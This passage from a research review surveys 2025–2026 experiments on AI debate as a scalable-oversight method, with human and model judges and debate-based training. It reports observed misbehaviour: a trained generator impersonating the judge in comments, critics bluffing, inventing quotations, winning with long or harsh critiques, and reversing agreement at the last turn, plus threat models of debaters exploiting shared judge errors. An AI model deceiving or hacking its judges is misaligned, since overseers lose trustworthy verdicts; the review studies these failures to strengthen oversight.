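The judges in New York University's 2023 trial had no opinion about the stories because they had never read them. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently when judges had strong existing views, or when a question was political or ethical. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tried harder conditions, in which some judges began with mistaken beliefs, some trusted the AI too readily, and some faced debaters who used rhetorical tricks. The researchers prompted models to argue but did not train them on the judges' verdicts, so these studies show how judges respond to debates but not what debaters would learn from winning them.

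### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judge disputed factual claims, such as those about COVID-19. Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 trial, was a co-author. People judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. Model judges given human personas did better than both the people and the models without personas.

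Each person in that study judged several debates, so one debate could have influenced their verdict on the next. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues avoided this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by showing each person only one debate. Carro works at the universities of Genoa and Buenos Aires, and most of the team is in Argentina. A Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder Program funded their study.

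The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The false statement in each pair fitted a broader mistaken belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that an accident in 2000 involved a test flight rather than a commercial one. About half the participants held the right broader belief and half the wrong one. They chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

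The 507 participants were divided among five arrangements, two of which involved group discussion. The other three gave these results:

| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single adviser, assigned the right or wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues took the second row as a sign that people had corrected their general belief as well as their answer, but that result was not clearly better than guessing.

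The result in the first row is encouraging but uncertain. Guessing would have scored 50% on average, so 57.6% is modest. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group. If many of the first answers were guesses, some of the gain may only be a recovery from an unlucky start. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

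The single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate, though not a very good one. Judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, and raising the threshold to 85% hardly helped. Khan and colleagues had found 94% accuracy with the same 75% threshold in 2024, but their judges could rely on quotations that a program had checked.

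### Rhetoric, speaking order and trust in AI

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, all at Brown University, tested whether a debater's style can change the verdict when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judge, who had not read the story, saw six speeches in which each side described the scene, made its case and replied to the other.

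The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's later speeches in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring* takes advantage of the weight people give to what they hear first.
- *Verbosity* makes the case longer.
- *Fallacies* replace sound reasoning with errors such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon* makes the case sound more expert.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (plausibly between 3 and 14) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. All four techniques seemed to work about equally well, but there were too few judges to confirm the effect of any one of them. Verbosity had the largest estimate, at 11.1 points, but those speeches also contained an extra reason, so length alone may not explain it.

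Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so typical rhetoric would probably have less effect. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might have more effect than these rewrites, because it could learn which techniques work on its judge.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may reflect an advantage to speaking first, or the second pair of stories may have been harder.

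Recognising the manipulation might protect judges. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it. Among those who explained their decisions, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggested that judges could work through a checklist of evidence, logic and replies before deciding, but did not test one.

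Knowing that an AI is usually right can also mislead a judge before any argument begins. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*, with funding from Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation. Gabriel Recchia works at Modulo Research, and the co-authors are at several other companies and universities. In their preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while the people meant to check it were right 69% of the time if they only chatted with it and 73% if they also saw the debate.

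In the main experiment, which did not use debate, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list made no overall difference. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, and GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

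When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after doing their research. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant who could not settle a legal question sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research would have helped a non-expert find the mistake.

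Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people chatting with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On exam questions, people were most accurate when they did not chat with the model. They may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That raises accuracy, but it gives no protection once the model knows more than the person about every question.

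In a debate, the same bias could favour whichever side defends the answer that the judge expects from the AI. Ideally, judges would not know which side that is. A critic can also present the contradicting evidence so that the judge does not have to find it, but Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with replies. Recchia also worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues on a study of debate itself, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

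### When debate helps a model judge

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges. The table shows six of them, in the version where the researchers did not tell the models what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
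| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate improved people's accuracy but not that of most models. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than people were, even though its accuracy fell. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate could add little. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell to slightly below chance.

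The researchers also told the models to hold a right or wrong general belief, to make them more like the human judges. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the wrong belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may have been following the first instruction.

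Debate did more for the model judges that Elasky and colleagues studied. Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving supported the project. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a second, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution, reads the exchange, and decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with a form of open consultancy, in which an adviser defends its own solution with no critic.

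They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right and wrong solutions. If 60% of solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 37.5% because it never catches a wrong one.

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported that debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. Their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics and reported that debate helped in five of eight pairings. The scores below are macro-F1.

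| Task, debater and judge | Solution alone | One adviser | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
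| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The critic's first message provided almost all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings from May, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the later replies. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore save money by asking for one critique.

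The seventh row counts as a success because the judge did better with debate than with the adviser. But the judge did just as well when shown only the solution, without arguments. The adviser had persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions, and debate only reversed that effect.

Elasky and colleagues proposed two conditions for debate to help:

1. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
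2. The judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

To test the second condition, the researchers looked at how judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings from May, the judges had almost always checked the solution themselves. In the other two, judges checked much less often when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge, for example, checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. A developer could test for both before relying on debate.

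The June results make the second condition less convincing. In the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge caught 87.5% of the relevant cases when the critic was right but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though the prompt told it to check for itself. A judge that copies a good critic will score well, but it offers little protection if the critic learns to mislead it.

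Julian Michael objected that a setup whose critic may agree is not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with extra steps around it. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and said they wanted to train models with both versions. In reply to the second, they reported ordinary accuracy, on which debate still led by about 11 points on the puzzles and 7.6 points in the successful programming pairing, but by only 2.5 and 5 points in the two successful mathematics pairings.

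### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and removed the contest between debaters. Most of the team is at the University of Chicago, which funded the work along with the US National Science Foundation. Their protocol borrows from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves:

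1. Two strong models answer a question independently. The protocol starts if they disagree.
2. Each writes an argument for its answer.
3. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
4. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other one.
5. Each writes a new argument. They repeat steps 3 to 5 until they agree or have had five turns.
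6. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers tested it on 620 multiple-choice questions from three very difficult exams, using only questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
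|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and exams. But with the first pair of models, hearing two separate advisers worked better than either method. On average, the judge would also have done slightly better by always believing the stronger model, although a real supervisor might not know which model is stronger.

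A simple formula explains why discussion can help a very weak judge. Let *T* be the probability that the two models agree on the right answer, *D* the probability that they never agree, and *q* the probability that the judge picks the right side of a dispute. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is about

*T* + *qD*.

In a debate where nobody can concede, *T* is 0 and *D* is 1, so accuracy equals *q*. If the judge can only guess between the two answers, *q* is 0.5, and Disagreement Resolution does better than debate whenever the models agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. A more capable judge has a higher *q* and benefits more from hearing the models argue. In a further test with the first pair of models, debate scored about three points higher than Disagreement Resolution when the stronger judges were used.

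The formula also shows the method's main weakness. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted what they agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, so the judge supervised almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models were honest and said that a dishonest one would be a similar problem for both methods. But the argument for debate depends on giving one model a reason to expose the other's lies, and Disagreement Resolution removes that reason. The 2018 proposal had rejected rewarding both debaters together because they could agree on the same lie. Disagreement Resolution may well be the better choice for models that are honest but sometimes mistaken.

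### Mistakes that every judge makes

None of these experiments let a debater search for a judge's weak points. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considered what would happen if one did. Irving modelled human judgement as a function,

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*,

which takes a question from the set *X* and returns a probability for each possible answer in *Y*, since people do not always answer alike. *M* is the imaginary procedure from AISI's safety case sketch that works through every argument, and it uses *H* to answer the questions at the ends of the branches.

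The basic requirement is that *M*(*H*), the result with real human answers, is safe. Asking many people evens out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make for the same reason.

Debate can make rare mistakes matter more, because the debaters influence which question the judge ends up answering. Suppose judges reliably get 1% of these final questions wrong, and a dishonest debater knows 300 ways to break up a false claim, each ending in a different question. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the 300 questions is one judges get wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The debater could then fool a judge almost every time, even if the judge answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly. Depending on the protocol, the opponent may be able to steer the debate away from that question.

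Irving pointed out that systematic bias can make the full procedure unsafe before training begins. He gave the example of AI companies that plan to have AI do safety research under human supervision, even though "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If both the judges and the developers want a scheme to be sound, even perfect play by the debaters may not reveal that it is flawed.

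In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, UK AISI calls for research on these errors and lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among their causes. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They asked other researchers for solutions and suggested replacing the single judge with a diverse jury. Voudouris had recently worked with Irving. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argued that cognitive and social science should play a major part in alignment research.

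A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. If seven jurors judge independently and each has a 65% chance of being right, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If a question triggers a bias the jurors share, so that each has only a 35% chance, the majority is right about 20% of the time and the jury does worse than a single juror.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of models. For the human juries, they combined answers that individuals gave before and after a debate. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The gains from before to after the debate were statistically significant under both methods, and both final scores were higher than the 57.6% for single judges. Discussion among jurors did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the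 debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

Model juries gained much less. The researchers gave each juror a right or wrong belief beforehand and compared panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with panels of several different models.

- Majority voting by three copies rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant improvement.
- Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.
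- Discussion in panels of seven drawn from five different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while discussion among seven copies slightly lowered it.
- Seven jurors were not reliably better than three.

Conformity caused most of the trouble in the panels of copies. When three copies had to agree, jurors in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and jurors in the majority 5%. In panels of seven copies, minority jurors who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels of seven, where minority jurors gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

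These results favour diverse juries, but the diverse jurors also had different personas, so the benefit might not have come from using different models. The researchers also did not try voting with diverse panels. More importantly, the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for a question on which all the jurors would make the same mistake. The experiment shows that juries can raise average accuracy, but it did not test whether they stop a debater from deliberately exploiting a shared error.

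### Which results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing debate with different things.

| Study | Judges | Task | Compared with | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Controversial factual claims | An adviser assigned a side | Better |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Little-known science and technology | Their own earlier answers | Better |
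| Carro and colleagues | Models | The same | Their own earlier answers | Mostly no better, sometimes worse |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | People | Law, surgery and Lojban | The AI's own answers | No better |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Detective stories | The same debates without rhetorical tricks | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the tricks |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Programming, puzzles and mathematics | An adviser who chose its own answer | Better in five of eight pairings |
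| Jiang and colleagues | Models | Exam questions on which strong models disagree | Two advisers who do not reply to each other | Worse on average |

The four results from human judges are compatible. People can improve on their first guess and still do no better than the AI would have done alone. Debate can also help on average while leaving judges open to manipulation. Liu and colleagues measured this vulnerability but did not test whether the debates helped.

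Differences in debate rules and judge ability may explain why the model results from Elasky and Jiang seem to conflict, even though the judges in both studies could see the whole question. Elasky's critic could agree with a good solution, while Jiang's debaters had to defend their first answers to the end. Jiang's judges were also very weak, and the weakest judge in Elasky's experiments gained nothing from debate either. Both studies suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability before debate is useful.

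Carro's results are harder to fit with that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were capable judges and did not improve, while people, who knew much less about the topics, did. Debate may help mainly when it gives judges information they lack. That would also explain its success in the experiments with hidden texts, but not the gains on puzzles and programs that the judge could see in full. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models trained to answer questions may not be used to judging arguments, which could explain why similar models respond so differently.

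There is still no good evidence that debate helps human judges more than an adviser that chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment, with human judges and a leading model as the adviser, in which any oversight method had helped more than this kind of adviser. Carro and colleagues used ordinary consultancy as their comparison instead.

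## Training models by debate, 2025–2026

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, but until 2026 most of the evidence came from experiments with people or with models that had not been trained to debate. Those experiments could not show whether a model rewarded according to the judge's decisions would learn to give better answers or to mislead the judge more skilfully.

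Earlier training experiments did not test whether debate improves a model's own answers. At Anthropic in 2023, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers measured how often the judge picked the right answer. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the debaters could not learn to choose better ones. In 2026, two teams trained models that wrote their own solutions, so they could check whether the solutions improved.

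### The Google DeepMind experiment

The more encouraging result came from Kenton and colleagues in August 2026. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics like this:

1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
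4. If a share *r* of the votes go to Alice, her reward is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*.
5. Training updates the model that plays Alice and Bob. The judge never changes.

Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions, and each could reason privately before writing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was supervising a stronger model, even though the judge and debaters saw the same problem.

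For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary RLAIF, with Alice and the judge but no Bob. They also trained a model using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an answer key replaces the judge. This second model gives a rough idea of the best result to expect.

Only Alice's first answer matters in the end, so Kenton and colleagues would discard Bob after training. They compare him to an attorney who argues one side as hard as he can, whatever the truth, and they accept that he may lie as long as the pressure he puts on Alice improves her answers.

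### How much debate helped

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training with the answer key outperformed RLAIF by 4.7 percentage points, and training by debate outperformed RLAIF by 2.1. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what RLAIF lost by relying on a fallible judge.

That percentage is imprecise because the researchers trained only one model with the answer key. Its true peak could plausibly be as low as 75.9%, in which case debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. They estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's true peak was higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because they had counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

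After peaking, accuracy fell with RLAIF as training continued but stayed close to its highest level with debate. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Slower training might explain part of this difference. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. A model that learns more slowly probably takes longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not rule out this explanation.

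#### Measuring the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0.

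Suppose Alice gets 70 problems right out of 100. A judge who accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. If Alice then learns to sound convincing, the judge might accept 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall from 87% to 75%, but its MCC would fall by more than half, to 0.33. The measure also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can detect judge hacking by either side.

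With RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

### What Alice and Bob learned

Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge also became less careful, accepting claims that Alice had not justified and shortening its written evaluations from about 3,000 words to 500.

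When Bob was present, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally said a problem was flawed. The judge worked through her solution and Bob's critique step by step.

The researchers instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. When the researchers told him to attack instead, he ended up behaving the same way. In some critiques he identified steps that Alice had skipped. In others he quibbled over the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, or claimed in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

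#### Why critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to believe longer critiques, so Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Penalties for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues concluded that judge hacking is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

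The 150-word limit may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error, which is the kind a judge most needs help to find. A limit that works for competition mathematics could therefore be a serious handicap on a long research report.

A separate test suggests that Bob could tell whether Alice's solutions were correct but struggled to convince the judge. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspected that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway.

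The task may have made persuasion harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so even after Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might still have had to solve the problem. In the 2018 proposal, one decisive flaw was supposed to spare the judge that work.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

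RLAIF with the weakened judge went wrong fastest. Adding a critique helped, and letting Alice rebut it helped further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critique. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already stable.

These results support the idea that debate can compensate for a weak judge, but the debates were poor. Bob bluffed, invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Alice replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after seeing the rebuttal than after seeing the critique alone.

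The researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." She soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers acknowledged that this is a mild test, since dropping an instruction is probably much easier than unlearning a harmful goal. When they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he was still inventing errors at the end of training, and the judge still believed him.

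### Critics that beat the judge

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues produced similar gains but much worse debates. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on mathematics problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Qwen3-30B's solutions became more accurate during training. Their final accuracy was higher with debate than with a single adviser addressing the judge, but lower than with an answer key. These results came from a single random seed.

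Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a version with two critiques, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final message, when the other side could no longer reply.

Solutions probably improved even as the judge became less reliable because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so a right solution only has to earn more than a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It wrongly rejects 90% of right solutions, but a right solution still earns Alice five times as much on average as a wrong one. She would stop learning only if the critic won every time, which may be why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits.

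Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the tasks. Before training began, Qwen3-30B had already largely mastered its problems and could judge solutions to them well. Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting each response to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Google DeepMind's model still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions.

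The length of the critiques is at least as likely an explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows several times as many words as Google DeepMind's longest limit, and Google DeepMind's critic models hacked the judge when they had no length limit. Nobody has varied the tasks and the word limit separately, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* considers both experiments and concludes that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is an open challenge.

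### Selecting arguments instead of training

Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. They generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker judge score them. They then calculated what would happen if each side submitted the best of *n* samples. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom out of *N*, the chance of its being the one submitted is

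(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers could raise *n* separately for solutions and critiques to see how much improving each one mattered. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment had only 28 questions, on programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs.

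On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge favored lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed this. On programming and puzzles, a rebuttal raised accuracy further, and debate helped more than letting the model think longer before it answered. On proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference, and an ordinary critique from an untrained critic was enough. However, Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics help only when they are better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little in most settings.

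One programming question shows how a critique can succeed partly for the wrong reason. The program has to calculate the average number of moves a counter needs to visit both points of a two-pointed star if it starts at the centre and moves at random. A faulty program gave 6. One critic also worked out 6, dismissed the match as an accident, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critic said the correct number was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct number is 5, so the second critic had found a case where the program fails but had miscalculated the answer, and the judge did not notice.

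### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, where debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues concluded from those runs that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the debaters improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from many samples |
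| Tasks | Mathematics with room to improve | Mathematics the model had largely mastered | Programming, puzzles and proofs |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect on solutions | More accurate, and stayed so | More accurate | More accurate with a critic |
| Effect of improving the critic | Necessary, but hacked the judge without a word limit | Judge rejected many right solutions | Almost none |

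The conflict could come from differences in how much pressure Alice was under. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, but reinforcement learning can teach it tricks it would otherwise almost never try. A fixed critic may be enough until Alice learns how to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's researchers raised this possibility and did not consider their result conclusive.

Selection also treats each question separately, so unlike training, it cannot find a trick that works on every question. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the model trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems, but the RLAIF model's ability to score well with the judge carried over fairly well. They suggested that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. A critic that seems adequate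 in a selection experiment could therefore fail in training.

The judges also differed. Arcadia Alignment's judge normally gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and its debaters could not reason in private. Some of its critics raised several false objections before finding a real one, which could have made the judge distrust the real one. Letting the judge reason did not change the conclusion about critics on the programming questions, but nobody tested debaters who could work out their objections in private.

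### Training with prover-estimator debate

None of these experiments used a protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), the Harvard researchers Guan and Hou tried to train models with one such protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater splits a claim into sub-claims and the other assigns each a probability. They used QuALITY questions and small Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

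A stronger model supplied the true answers to the sub-claims. For a sub-claim with true value *y* (1 if true, 0 if false) and estimated probability *p*, the estimator's penalty was (*y* − *p*)². An estimator that cannot tell true sub-claims from false ones can avoid larger penalties by always answering 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the sub-claim is true or false. The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, because the theory assumes an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover does.

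Neither model learned much. In a sample debate after training, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it could read the story. The prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero, and its behaviour hardly changed.

Guan and Hou describe this in their abstract as convergence to degenerate strategies, but the prover barely changed, so it seems more accurate to say that learning never really started. They did not interpret the result as refuting the theory, though they considered the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to establish with small models, short debates and unreliable labels. They did not test obfuscated arguments, because the models failed at ordinary ones.

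The experiment is therefore weak evidence against prover-estimator debate, but it supports the argument in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. A proof that an equilibrium exists does not show that training will find it. The reward for honesty may also be too small to distinguish from noise during training. If an honest prover's reward averages 1/256, as it does with three rounds and a stability limit of 4, and the reward from a single debate typically varies by 0.5, it takes about 16,000 debates to reduce the random error in the average to 1/256.

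The later protocol from Li and colleagues may be easier to train with, but a model would still have to learn to split claims sensibly, which Guan and Hou's prover could not do. The debates that have trained models successfully so far are simple exchanges with no comparable guarantee.

### DeepSeek trains a critic of the critic

A method that shares some parts with debate had already worked in large-scale training by November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. An answer key is little help in this training, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

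They first trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way. If the mathematicians' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

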